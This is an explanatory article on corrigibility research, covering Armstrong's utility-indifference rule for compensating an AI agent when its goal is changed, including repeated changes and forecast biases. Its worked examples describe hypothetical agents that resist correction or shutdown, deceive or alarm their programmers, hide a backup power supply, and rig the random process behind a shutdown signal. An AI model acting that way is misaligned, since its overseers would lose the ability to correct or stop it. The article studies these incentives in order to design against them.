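# Repeated compensated changes of an agent's goal, and changes that affect their own compensation

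## What is a compensated change of goal?

A compensated change of goal replaces an artificial agent's goal in a way that leaves the agent indifferent to whether the replacement happens. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea between 2010 and 2017. When the goal changes, the agent receives a credit for what it expected to achieve under the old goal and a debit for what it expects to achieve under the new one, so its total expectation stays the same. The idea is part of research on corrigible agents, which have no motive to prevent or manipulate correction or shutdown by the people responsible for them.

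An agent's goal here is a utility function, which gives each possible course of events a number, higher for better. An agent rarely knows which course of events an action will bring about, so it multiplies each number by the probability of that course of events given the action, then adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's basic slogan as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. For example, an even chance of a utility of 20 or 0 has an expected utility of 10, so the agent prefers it to a certain utility of 9.

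An agent's choices depend only on how the utilities of different outcomes compare. Adding 6 to the utility of every outcome therefore doesn't change its choices, but if the 6 is added only to outcomes in which a certain button gets pressed, the agent may start to care a good deal about the button. Compensation relies on both facts, because a constant can balance two branches of the future against each other before a change and then have no effect on any decision after it.

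### Why an agent resists a new goal

Suppose an agent pursues u and its programmers would like it to pursue v. The agent judges the change by u, and a future self that pursues v will usually do badly by that standard, so the agent has an incentive to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that this incentive remains even if the agent knows its programmers meant to give it v all along, because u doesn't depend on which goal they intended. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from the same observation about almost any goal, and adds that a change of goal is much the same as shutdown, since the updated agent in effect replaces the original.

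*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument using agents that can rewrite their own utility function at any step. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that it can use to install a utility function that always returns the top score. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future. If it foresees the effects of the rewrite and scores them with its current function, it keeps that function, because a future self with a trivial goal would win no games. This eases the worry about agents tampering with their own goals, but the same way of valuing the future gives the agent a reason to stop programmers from changing its goal.

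One way to get an agent to accept a change is to compensate it, an approach Soares and colleagues studied with a shutdown button. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent values its normal work at 10 and shutdown at 4, with an even chance that the programmers press the button. The agent expects 7. If deceiving them lowers the value of its work by 1 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it deceives them. Now raise the value of shutdown to 16. The agent expects 13 if it behaves, but 15.3 if it gives up 1 from the value of its work to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, perhaps by alarming the programmers on purpose. With shutdown worth exactly 10, the agent gains nothing from either trick. But a value set in advance matches the value of the work only while the agent's prospects stay the same. After a setback the agent would again have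 a reason to cause a press, and after a stroke of luck it would have a reason to prevent one. The compensation therefore has to follow the agent's expectations up to the moment of the change.

### The rule for one change

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes what the agent maximises as an overall utility U, which consists of the current goal plus a constant:

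U = u + C

C holds whatever compensation earlier changes have left behind, and is zero before the first. When the signal to adopt v arrives, the overall utility becomes

U = v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u) + C

The compensation term is E(u|u→u) − E(v|u→v). E(v|u→v) is the expected value of v given that the change goes through. Subtracting it removes everything the agent could expect to gain by moving to v, so an easy new goal is no more attractive than a hard one. E(u|u→u) is the kept value of u, which is the value of u the agent would expect if it kept u from now on. Adding it compensates the agent for what it loses by giving up u.

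Suppose that in a first change, u is worth 10 if kept and v is worth 4 if adopted. Before the signal, the agent expects 10. After it, U = v − 4 + 10 = v + 6, and since the agent expects 4 from v, it still expects 10. If it blocked the signal through an action that lowers u by 1, it would expect only 9. If it provoked the signal through an action that lowers u by the same amount, it would also expect 9, because the 10 in the formula would fall to 9. The agent therefore does neither. After the change, the 6 is fixed but v can still vary, so the agent has every reason to work for its new goal. If it finds a way to raise v to 5, its overall utility rises to 11.

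The credit depends on the expected value of u if the agent keeps u as its goal, but this hardly ever happens, because in practice the signal arrives and the agent changes. Armstrong therefore sends the signal through a random process that almost always lets it pass but has a minute probability of blocking it permanently. In a post from the year before, he suggested one chance in 10^100. Because this probability is above zero, the agent can condition on the signal being blocked. It considers the worlds in which the signal failed, assumes it remains a u-maximiser in them, and calculates the expected value of u. If the probability were exactly zero, the calculation would divide zero by zero. The device has its own faults, which become serious when further changes may follow. The rule also needs finite expectations, so Armstrong requires either bounded utility functions or an agent that can produce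 only a bounded amount of utility.

Before the change, the agent makes decisions as if it expected to keep u, because the credit depends on how well it would have done by u if it had kept u. It doesn't need to believe anything false to do this, and it knows that the signal will almost certainly get through.

The rule covers only changes that arrive through a designated channel, the only route by which the agent will accept a change. Readers of the earlier post worried that such an agent would be just as calm about a saboteur or a memory fault rewriting its goal. Armstrong answered that a change outside the specified process brings no compensation, so the agent defends itself against it as any maximiser would. Somebody still has to specify that process, and the rule doesn't specify which changes are good, so the agent will make stupid changes to its goal if the criteria are stupid.

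### From a detonator to a change of values

The idea of a blocked change is older than its use for new goals. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that minds being destroyed will neutralize the detonator before it defects. An AI indifferent to the explosion has no reason to add that step, which would only make its plan more complicated and more likely to fail, so the detonator would probably still work when needed.

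To produce the indifference, Armstrong let the explosion depend on a random event and corrected the AI's utility function in the worlds where the event sets off the charge:

corrected u = u − E(u|signal passes) + E(u|signal blocked)

Armstrong applied the correction separately to each group of worlds that share a history up to the event. Within a group, the average over the worlds where the signal passes then equals the average over the worlds where it does not, and a few lines of algebra are enough to prove this. He recommended a quantum measurement as the random event, so that the probability would stay fixed and the AI could not discover beforehand that one outcome was impossible. Conveniently, people can apply the method without understanding u. It also leaves the AI's beliefs unchanged. People had proposed convincing the AI that nobody would ever press the button, but Armstrong later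 objected that this is hard to define and gives a powerful reasoner a false belief, with unpredictable effects.

Changing an agent's values raises the same difficulty as the detonator. Armstrong's 2015 paper describes an agent evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which value is right. It knows they will answer "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and expects a utility of 1. If it does not ask, it can cause three deaths, which it half values, and expects 1.5, so it avoids asking. Armstrong set out conditions under which an agent uncertain about its values would have no such motive, but he could not say how to build one. He turned to compensation as a rougher and more direct method.

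His first attempt at a formula for new goals failed. Armstrong (2014), in *Proper value learning through indifference*, begins with a bargain. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Somebody who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam need not replace the whole £10. A gift of £9 to the malaria charity is enough, because the donor counts the £10 to Oxfam as worth the missing £1. Similarly, the price at which Gandhi should agree to become a murderer is the difference, by Gandhi's present values, between what the present Gandhi would do and what the murderous one would do. Applied to an agent with old goal v and new goal w, this reasoning gives

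U = w + E(v|v→v) − E(v|v→w) + C

Both expectations here are expectations of v. Suppose w = v − 10, which is the same goal with 10 subtracted from the value of every outcome. The agent behaves identically under either goal, so the two expectations are equal and cancel, leaving only w. The agent will resist this change, because it ends up 10 worse off even though its behavior stays the same. If instead w = v + 10, the agent ends up 10 better off and would sacrifice up to 10 units of value to bring the change about.

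The corrected rule subtracts the expected value of the new goal:

U = w + E(v|v→v) − E(w|v→w) + C

If v is worth 10, then w = v − 10 is worth 0, and the agent expects 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 after the change. For w = v + 10, the sum is 20 + 10 − 20, which is also 10. Armstrong concluded that he had modelled the wrong agent in the failed version. Gandhi weighs the offer by his old values, so compensation measured in those values is right for him. The agent in this design maximises U, which contains w after the change, so the subtracted term has to cancel w. The failed version is the 2010 correction from the detonator formula, with the new goal as the first term and the other terms unchanged. That correction worked for shutdown because u was the measure both before and after the event.

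A commenter on the post gave a shorter derivation of the same result. If the change must leave the expected overall utility the same, the added constant k must satisfy E(w|v→w) + k = E(v|v→v), and only the corrected term does. Armstrong agreed. Another commenter noticed that an agent maximising only "v plus past constants" would not care about a constant due to be added later. For the rule to influence the agent before the change, U has to include future constants.

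### What Armstrong proved

Theorem 4.1 of the 2015 paper shows that the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the transition and as a pure v-maximiser after it, and that it gains no utility by blocking or encouraging the transition. Armstrong derives this from three lemmas. Two of them show that the agent also gains nothing by influencing which new goal it receives or how well that goal will be achieved. The third, Lemma 4.4, is about timing.

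In Lemma 4.4, the agent can either act now and raise the expected value of u by a, or wait and raise it by b later. It knows that it will be pursuing v by the time the later opportunity comes, and so will not take it. According to the lemma, the agent nevertheless acts now if a is greater than b, and waits if b is greater than a.

For the proof, let u be worth 0 if the agent does neither. Before the change, the agent anticipates the utility U = v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u) + C. The first two terms cancel in expectation, and C does not depend on what the agent does now, so its choice depends only on E(u|u→u). If it acts now, that term equals a, because the gain is already made and an agent that kept u could add nothing to it. If it waits, the term equals b, because an agent that kept u would take the later opportunity. The agent therefore chooses the option with the larger value.

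With a = 6 and b = 10, the agent waits. The change arrives, the agent receives a credit of 10, and nobody takes either opportunity. An ordinary u-maximiser that foresaw the change would have taken the 6 while it could. Armstrong wants the agent to forgo the 6, because an agent that rushed to serve its old goal before a change would be planning around the change. The drawback is that the agent doesn't prepare for its next goal either. Armstrong concedes that it will give up anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain in what it values now, and says that indifference requires this.

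An indifferent agent also does not protect the means of changing its goal. It might take apart the button that triggers the change if it needed the materials. The 2017 post *Learning values versus indifference* makes the same point about learning, stating that compensation removes the incentive to manipulate the learning process but provides no incentive to preserve it.

### Corrective rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, restated the rule for reinforcement learning, where an agent tries to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Their agent should maximise a reward R up to time t and a different reward R′ afterwards. A history h is the record of observations and actions so far, and a policy is a rule that selects actions given a history. Definition 16 introduces a corrective reward, which the agent receives once, just after t:

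C(R, R′, h) = V\*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

V\*(R, h) is the most R that any policy could be expected to collect from that point. V(R′, π, h) is the R′ that the agent expects to collect under its own policy π. The agent maximises the expected total of R′ + C. According to Theorem 17, its policy is then optimal for R up to time t and for R′ after it.

The second half of the theorem follows because after t the agent has already received C, and only R′ can still vary. For the first half, at any time before t the agent expects C to subtract as much as it expects to receive from R′, because its current forecast of the forecast it will make at t + 1 equals its current forecast. That leaves the expected value of V\*(R, h) just after t, which the agent maximises by following the best policy for R until then. The proof does not require any change to be blocked. Armstrong and O'Rourke obtain the kept value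 by maximising over policies in a model of the world, and they assume that the agent has the true model.

Their example is a robot at a concert. At the door it decides who gets a wristband marking them as an adult, and later it serves drinks at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it gives to somebody with a wristband. It loses 1 if it asks for identification, and 1 if a human, who checks one guest in a hundred, finds that it misjudged a guest's age. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance is a correct guide two times in three. If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look adult, its expected reward is 149/300 per guest. If it gives one to everybody, its expected reward is 99/100, so it does that. Suppose the robot instead pursues the door reward first, then switches to the bar reward, and receives a corrective reward in between. This correction subtracts whatever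 the robot expects to earn from drinks, so it gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. It goes back to judging by appearance, and at the bar it still serves whoever has a wristband.

The theorem covers a single change of goal at a fixed time, with no later changes. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong also describes how the agent would choose under a sequence of goals, and remarks that no transition alters the expected value of U. But each of his lemmas covers only one transition, and the kept value in Lemma 4.4 assumes that u is permanent. The debit E(v|u→v) is equally clear as long as v is the last goal the agent will have. If a third goal w may later replace v, the value the agent expects from v depends on whether it takes that replacement into account, and on the compensation it will receive when the replacement happens.

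## What happens to the compensation when one change follows another?

Programmers will probably want to change an agent's goal more than once, because people are unlikely to get the goals exactly right in only two tries (Armstrong and Åslund, *Indifference*, 2019). Under Armstrong's rule, each change adds a constant, and the sum of these constants is the running balance.

Take an agent that starts with u₀ and later receives u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. Two forecasts of each goal enter the balance. Write sₖ for the value the agent expects from uₖ at the start, when it adopts the goal, and eₖ for the kept value of uₖ at the end, when the next goal replaces it. The first change credits e₀ and debits s₁, the second credits e₁ and debits s₂, and after n changes the balance is

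Cₙ = (e₀ − s₁) + (e₁ − s₂) + … + (eₙ₋₁ − sₙ)

The agent then maximises U = uₙ + Cₙ. In Armstrong's notation for the kth change, eₖ₋₁ is E(uₖ₋₁|uₖ₋₁→uₖ₋₁) and sₖ is E(uₖ|uₖ₋₁→uₖ). The agent calculates both when that change happens. In the calculations below, sₖ means the value of uₖ if the agent keeps uₖ for good. This interpretation needs separate justification when the agent foresees further changes.

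### Armstrong's claims about a chain

Nobody has to fix the sequence of goals in advance. Armstrong assumes only some rule that determines the next goal. At each stage t, the agent picks the action a that maximises

E(uₜ | a, uₜ→uₜ)

This is the expected value of the current goal, assuming the next change fails permanently. The balance doesn't appear in the formula because the past constants are the same whatever the agent does now. The next goal doesn't appear either, because it cancels against its own debit, as in a single change.

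Armstrong also claims that the expected value of U at the outset equals the expected value of a u₀ that never changes, however many changes follow. *Proper value learning through indifference* suggests that this could be the defining property of the approach, since it means that the agent can't gain extra utility by influencing its own values. Armstrong and Åslund prove a similar result for agents whose reward functions may change at every time step. At any point, such an agent expects as much as it would if its reward functions never changed again.

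A footnote in the 2015 paper qualifies the claim. The rule uses the case where one particular change fails, whereas the claim concerns an agent whose goal never changes, and the two cases can differ when other agents are involved. For example, a trading partner might offer better terms to an agent with a permanent goal, but not because of a single failed signal, which the partner may know nothing about. Armstrong doesn't see this as a problem specific to his design, because others can penalise any agent for the motives it has or lacks.

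A commenter on the 2014 post thought the result made the method unnecessary. If C contains all the future adjustments, the nested expectations reduce to the expected value of v in a world where every change fails. The commenter argued that the programmers might as well give the agent a very high prior probability that each change will fail, since the agent would draw the same implausible inferences either way. Armstrong replied that his agent has no incorrect beliefs and just gains nothing from knowing that a change is likely. This answers the point about beliefs, but the two agents still plan in the same way. For example, an agent that receives a new goal every morning will spend each day on plans that need years to produce results, then abandon them the next morning.

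### The balance along a single path

Armstrong's result is about what the agent expects at the outset. The derivation below covers what happens afterwards. It uses only his rule, but it is not in his paper.

Just after the nth change, the agent expects sₙ from its new goal, so it expects sₙ + Cₙ overall. The debit for each earlier goal can go next to the credit for the same goal, which gives

expected U = s₀ + (e₀ − s₀) + (e₁ − s₁) + … + (eₙ₋₁ − sₙ₋₁)

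Each bracket is how much the forecast for one goal changed while the agent was pursuing it. The newest forecast, sₙ, no longer appears. Expected U is therefore the first forecast plus all later revisions of the kept value of the goal the agent had at the time.

Suppose the agent first expects 10 from u₀. Its work goes well, and by the first change the kept value has risen to 12. It adopts u₁, from which it expects 8, so the compensation term is 12 − 8 = 4. The work on u₁ then goes a little worse, and the kept value has fallen to 7 by the second change. The agent adopts u₂, from which it expects 30, so the second compensation term is 7 − 30 = −23, which takes the balance from +4 to −19.

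| Moment | Current goal | Value expected from it | Running balance | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | u₀ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Just before the first change | u₀ | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Just after the first change | u₁ | 8 | +4 | 12 |
| Just before the second change | u₁ | 7 | +4 | 11 |
| Just after the second change | u₂ | 30 | −19 | 11 |

Expected U changes only while the agent is working on a goal, between one goal change and the next. It ends at 11, which is the original 10, plus the rise of 2 in u₀, minus the fall of 1 in u₁. The 30 that the agent expects from u₂ has no effect on it. If the agent had expected only 3 from u₂, the balance would have been 4 + 7 − 3 = 8, and expected U would still have been 11.

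Expected U is also unaffected if the value available from a goal changes while the agent is pursuing a different one. Suppose the agent uses up the materials for u₀ while working on u₁, reducing the value it could get from u₀ from 12 to 2. If the programmers bring back u₀ instead of moving on to u₂, the agent adopts u₀ when its expected value is 2. The balance is 4 + 7 − 2 = 9, and expected U is again 11. The agent therefore had no reason to save the materials, even if it knew u₀ would return.

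### Why no change is expected to pay

Constancy means that the possible revisions to expected U average out to zero when the agent looks ahead from the start. Expected U can still change along a particular path, as it did in the example, where it started at 10 and ended at 11.

Armstrong gives the reason in an earlier part of the 2015 paper, where he discusses probabilities. Suppose an agent is about to learn whether o is true. If it is, the agent's probability for some hypothesis h will become P(h|o), and otherwise P(h|¬o). The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, equals the probability the agent has now:

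P(h|o) · P(o) + P(h|¬o) · P(¬o) = P(h)

This property is called "conservation of expected evidence". Armstrong relates it to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, by which, roughly, an agent that knows what probability it will assign to something tomorrow should assign that probability today. The same reasoning applies to expected values. If an agent is sure that its forecast for u₀ will rise to 12 tomorrow, the forecast should already be 12. If it expects 10 from u₀ and thinks that tomorrow's news will move the forecast to either 12 or 8, it must consider the two equally likely.

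The forecasts average out this way only if the agent maximises its current goal, because the kept value is calculated on the assumption that it will. Suppose the best action for u₀ keeps the forecast at 10 on average, while another action would move it to 11 or 7 with equal probability, for an average of 9. The new goal cancels against its own debit, so no later change can make up for the loss of 1. The agent therefore acts as a pure maximiser of whatever goal it currently has.

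The timing of a change doesn't matter either, under conditions described below. If the agent changes its goal when the forecast for u₀ has risen to 12, it receives a credit of 12 whatever happens to u₀ afterwards. An agent that keeps u₀ also expects 12, because its possible later gains and losses balance on average. A gambler in a fair game likewise can't improve the average result by choosing when to leave.

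### Fixed constants and choices

After the second change in the example, the agent maximises u₂ − 19. A plan that brings 30 is still better by 2 than one that brings 28, because the balance lowers both by 19.

A formal proof in Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) relies on the same fact. Authorised people can replace his agent's reward function through an input terminal, and each replacement adds a balancing term equal to the value of the old reward function minus the value of the new one. Both values depend on the state the agent is already in and not on what it does next, so Holtman can take them out of the maximisation without changing which action is best.

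Before a change, the term is not yet a constant, because the agent can still raise or lower the credit it will receive for u₁ while it pursues u₁. This gives the agent a reason to keep working.

The balance is harmless only if designers add it to every outcome, including any they score separately. Suppose they give shutdown an overall utility of 0, without the balance. If the agent expects 30 from u₂ by working, it prefers to work, because 30 − 19 = 11. If a setback then lowers the 30 to 15, work is worth 15 − 19 = −4 overall, so the agent prefers shutdown, even if u₂ itself rates shutdown at 0 and work at 15.

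### How the balance grows

Immediately after a change, the balance equals expected U minus the value the agent expects from its newest goal. In the example, the balance is 11 − 30 = −19. A large balance can therefore come from the scale of the newest goal or from the accumulated revisions.

Changing the scale of a goal may not change the agent's behavior, but it can still change the balance. A reader of the 2014 post worked through a case based on Armstrong's charity example, in which the agent has £10 to give away. Under its old goal v, each pound to the Against Malaria Foundation is worth 1 and each pound to Oxfam is worth 0.1. Under its new goal, they are worth 10 and 1. The agent gives everything to the malaria charity under either goal, but the donation is worth 10 by the old one and 100 by the new one, so the change adds 10 − 100 = −90 to the balance. If the programmers later restored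 v and nothing else had happened, the next term would be +90, returning the balance to zero.

Revisions don't cancel in this way. Suppose the forecast for each goal rises or falls by 1 before the next change, with equal probability and independently of the others. The average total is always zero, but the total on any one path tends to move away from zero. Its standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is 10 after 100 changes and 100 after 10,000. The standard deviation grows without limit as the number of changes increases. An agent with a balance of −100 may have had a long run of setbacks that it couldn't have predicted and that the changes didn't cause.

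Some changes require no compensation. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (2017) considers a learning agent whose value estimates don't depend on the policy it is following. If people interrupt such an agent by changing its policy but not its reward, its estimate stays the same, so the compensation is zero.

### Why the utilities have to be bounded

Armstrong's rule requires bounded utility even for a single change. If the agent adopts a goal with infinite expected value at any stage in a chain of changes, the debit makes the balance minus infinity, and no finite credit can offset it. Every action then looks equally bad under that goal and all later ones.

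Finite values also cause trouble if there is no limit to their size. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss is ahead by the original stake after the first win. An agent with influence over its own changes could try the same thing. It adopts a goal whose forecast will soon rise or fall by 1 with equal probability. If the forecast falls, the agent arranges a change to a goal whose forecast will move by 2, then by 4, and so on until a forecast rises. Its expected U is then 1 higher than at the start, and it keeps the gain by moving to a goal with a settled value. Each change is fair, but if there is no limit on the stakes or the number of changes, the agent is practically certain to gain.

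Limiting how far each forecast can move removes the profit. Suppose that no forecast can move by more than 512, which allows ten attempts with stakes of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. The agent gains 1 with probability 1023/1024. With probability 1/1024, all ten forecasts fall and it loses 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1023. Its average gain is therefore zero.

If the chain of changes never ends, however, bounded goals aren't enough. An agent could risk 1 each time and continue until it was ahead by 1. With fair and independent revisions, this eventually happens with probability one, although the average wait is infinite. The formal models of repeated change exclude this with a second condition. Armstrong and Åslund assume either a finite number of turns or bounded rewards with a suitable discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. They require every expected total to be defined and finite.

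Holtman limits the size of the reward at each step to a bound B and multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, for each step of delay. If B = 1 and γ = 0.9, the value of any reward function lies between −10 and 10, so a balancing term can't exceed 20 in size. Even if a change took place at every step, the discounted total of all the terms could not exceed 200. Discounting therefore limits how much a long run of setbacks can matter from any given point, though it doesn't prevent such runs.

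### What biased forecasts do

The argument for constancy assumes that revisions average zero. Suppose the agent regularly undervalues each new goal by 1 on adopting it, and discovers the mistake before the next change. It values u₁ at 8 when the true value is 9, so the rule debits only 8. When the forecast rises to 9, expected U rises by 1, and at the next change the agent receives a credit of 9 and keeps the gain. The agent therefore gains 1 from each completed change, or 100 from a hundred of them.

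An agent that can foresee this has a reason to seek changes. If it can bring one about by giving up 0.5 by the measure of its current goal, its credit falls by 0.5, but it gains 1 from the undervalued new goal, for a net gain of 0.5. It will give up anything up to 1 for each change. If the agent regularly overvalued new goals by 1 instead, it would lose 1 with every change and would give up as much as 1 to prevent one.

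The gain depends on the difference between the two forecasts of the same goal. If the next change comes before the agent notices that u₁ is worth 9, the credit is also 8, and the errors cancel. An agent that profits from undervaluation would therefore prefer enough time between changes to discover each mistake.

The agent could make errors of this kind without distorting a forecast on purpose, because to calculate the debit it has to predict how well it will pursue a goal it has not yet started on. *Proper value learning through indifference* acknowledges that the agent must assess its own future defectiveness at achieving its goals, which exposes the formula to "the usual Löbian problems", logical difficulties that arise when a system tries to prove that its own reasoning is reliable. An agent that has not worked on a goal may also overlook the best ways to achieve it, and so undervalue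 it. Or it may compare many rough plans and choose the one with the most exaggerated estimate, which would lead it to overvalue the goal.

A perfect Bayesian reasoner could not exploit a bias in its own forecasts. If it knew that it undervalued new goals by 1, it would add 1 to the forecast, and the debit would rise with it. The danger is greater when something other than the agent's own beliefs determines the compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that designers should calculate everything in the agent's model of the world when it differs from the true one. A more accurate calculation would make things worse. If the agent expects 8 from u₁ and the designers debit the true value of 9, the agent expects to lose 1 and resists the change. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* likewise defines the compensation by the agent's own valuation, and Armstrong and Åslund require each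 agent to use its own probability estimates.

This precaution may still not be enough for an agent that learns by trial and error. After many changes, each followed by a rise of about 1, the agent might learn that changes lead to higher totals without correcting the forecasts that produce the rise. It would then seek changes out of habit, even though each compensation term was correct according to the agent's estimates at the time.

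Armstrong and O'Rourke worry that the corrective reward isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest deliberately introducing a very small bias by subtracting only (1 − ε) times the value of the new reward, where ε is a small positive number, and they think the agent would probably still behave as their theorem describes. They propose this for a single transition, but in a chain the agent would gain ε times the value of the new goal at every change. With ε = 0.01, the change to u₁ in the example would yield 0.08 and the change to u₂ would yield 0.3, so the agent would slightly prefer frequent changes and goals with large values. A hundred changes to goals worth 30 would yield 30 in total, three times what the agent originally expected from u₀.

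## What must the agent assume about later changes when it prices this one?

To calculate the compensation term for a change from goal u to goal v, the agent has to forecast how well it will achieve v. If a third goal w will replace v next month, the agent will achieve much less of v than if it keeps v permanently. The compensation for the change from v to w depends in turn on how well the agent expects to achieve w, and therefore on whether a fourth goal will follow. If the chain had no end, an agent that tried to trace every later change before calculating the first compensation term would never finish.

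### Permanent blocking

Armstrong stops the regress for the old goal by making every block permanent, so that "no further transition is allowed". The credit E(u|u→u) therefore doesn't depend on any later goal.

A variation on Lemma 4.4 shows that the block's permanence matters. In the earlier example, the agent passed up a gain of 6 now for one of 10 later. In the variation, the block lasts only a day, and then the programmers resend the signal and it gets through. If the later opportunity comes after that, the agent will miss it in every world. Waiting then earns a credit of 0, so the agent takes the 6. It also now has a reason to resist, because cutting the wire for good would let it wait for the 10.

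Armstrong gives no matching instruction for the new goal. In a chain of changes, the debit E(v|u→v) could mean the value of v if the agent keeps v for good, or the value of v given that w will soon replace it.

### Why the debit needs the same assumption

Armstrong doesn't work through the two readings, but his rule is enough to decide between them. Let u be worth 10 if the agent keeps it. Let v be worth 8 if the agent keeps it and 3 if w soon replaces it. The agent expects 6 from w, the last goal.

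Debiting 3 would give the agent 5 extra utility, though 3 may seem the natural figure because it is how much of v the agent will really achieve. After the first change, the overall utility is U = v − 3 + 10 = v + 7. At the second change, the agent receives a credit of 8 for v, calculated by assuming a permanent block. The overall utility becomes U = w − 6 + 8 + 7 = w + 9. Since the agent expects 6 from w, it expects 15 in total, up from the 10 it started with. The extra 5 appears because the agent values v at 3 when it adopts v and at 8 when it gives it up.

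With a debit of 8, the first change gives U = v − 8 + 10 = v + 2 and the second gives U = w − 6 + 8 + 2 = w + 4. The agent expects 10, as it did at the start.

An agent that debits 3 will seek goals that won't last. It will sacrifice up to 5 units of u to bring about the change to v, and some other goals would bring it even more. One worth 100 if kept and 1 if soon withdrawn would bring it 99. It gains most from ambitious goals that take years to produce anything and that the programmers are about to abandon.

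The agent profits even if the second change never happens. If the programmers change their minds and leave v in place, it expects 8 from v, and 8 + 7 is also 15. The profit comes from the agent's forecast at the time of the first change. If it thinks at that point that w will soon replace v with probability q, it debits 8 − 5q and gains 5q. It therefore benefits from anything that makes an early replacement look likely at that point, such as persuading the programmers to schedule one.

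Designers might try to fix this by making the credits equally realistic. Suppose u is worth only 4 if v soon replaces it. In the table, the first number is the credit for u, and the bracket is the later credit for v minus the earlier debit for v. The terms for w cancel in every row.

| Credit assumes the old goal | Debit assumes the new goal | Calculation | Expected U with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
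| lasts for good | lasts for good | 10 + (8 − 8) | 10 |
| lasts for good | soon gives way | 10 + (8 − 3) | 15 |
| soon gives way | soon gives way | 4 + (3 − 3) | 4 |
| soon gives way | lasts for good | 4 + (3 − 8) | −1 |

If both forecasts are realistic, the terms for v cancel. But the agent then expects 4 if the changes go ahead and 10 if it prevents them, so it resists. It is indifferent only when both forecasts assume that the goal is permanent.

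An agent that traced the whole chain would calculate the same debit. Once w has replaced v, the overall utility no longer contains v, only the credit of 8 for it, and w and its own debit cancel out. Adopting v is therefore worth 8 to the agent, even though it will achieve only 3 of v. With more goals in the chain, the same reasoning works backwards from the last one. The agent doesn't need to know what w is or when it will replace v, because a correct forecast of all the later compensation adds up to the kept value of v. Holtman later expressed this dependence as a recursive definition.

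### A failed change and an unchanging goal

"Kept for good" can still mean either that somebody tries to change the goal and the signal fails, or that nobody ever tries. Armstrong admits in footnote 29, which is about other agents, that these two cases can differ.

In a chain of changes, the difference can affect the running balance. Suppose v is worth 8 to an agent whose goal nobody has tried to change, but only 6 after a failed attempt, because customers hear of the attempt and leave. If the debit is based on the undisturbed agent and the credit on the failed attempt, the agent is debited 8 when it adopts v and credited 6 when it gives v up. It loses 2, so it has a reason to resist adopting v.

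The two forecasts cancel if they refer to the same event. The debit for v must be the value the agent expects from v given that the next signal, whenever it comes, fails permanently. The agent then debits 6 and later receives 6. However, its expected overall utility now equals that of an agent whose first change failed, which may be less than that of an agent whose goal nobody ever questioned.

### Planning for the world where the change failed

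In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, Armstrong (2017) writes that after a failed change, people might try again to change the goal, try to shut the agent down, or panic because an event of tiny probability has happened. His original 2010 construction doesn't rule this out, because it places no restriction on how the worlds being compared may differ after the random event. A permanent block prevents further changes of goal through the designated channel, but people can still unplug the agent.

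These reactions affect what the agent does before the change, because it chooses the action that maximises u in the blocked worlds. Suppose the programmers would respond to a failed change by cutting the power, which would leave u worth 2 instead of 10. The agent could give up 1 unit of u to hide a second power supply and keep running. Its credit would then be 9 instead of 2, so it hides the supply. The change goes ahead as planned, and the agent now has a new goal and a hidden power supply.

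Repeated changes make this worse. Under each goal, the agent prepares for the confrontation that would follow if the next change failed, and those preparations remain after the goal is replaced. The agent has no reason to dismantle them unless they interfere with its current goal.

### Infinite improbability drives

The strange worlds would disappear if the credit came from worlds where people decide not to send the signal. *Corrigibility* models the shutdown button this way. Its model credits the agent with the value of u given that nobody presses the button, so no random event is needed. But in 2014 Benja Fallenstein, one of the paper's authors, showed that the agent can exploit the comparison.

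The agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. If nobody presses the button, the ticket must have won. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 under u, a winning ticket raises this to 100, and a losing ticket lowers it to 9. The agent values the plan at 100, however poor the odds, because it counts only the worlds where nobody presses the button. It therefore prefers the plan to ordinary work, even though the device will almost certainly press the button. Fallenstein compared this to having an "infinite improbability drive", the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, because the agent acts as if it could make unlikely things happen at will.

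The Arbital article *Utility indifference* describes the same fault in a design that gives fixed weights to two goals. The normal goal has a weight of 75% in worlds where the shutdown button is not pressed, and the shutdown goal has a weight of 25% in worlds where it is. In its example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which would be very bad by the normal goal. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then behaves as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%, although the chance is still 99%.

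Armstrong's random block defeats the lottery plan. The credit now comes from worlds where the device sent the signal but the signal failed, and in those worlds the ticket has lost. With a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the plan is worth just over 9, so the agent prefers ordinary work. Fallenstein accepted that the block works as long as the agent can't influence it. If the agent can, it makes sure the signal always goes out and rigs the random process to block the signal only when the ticket wins. The ticket then wins in all the blocked worlds, so the plan is again worth 100.

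Armstrong and O'Rourke later made this requirement precise. They call an event unriggable if, at every point in every history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

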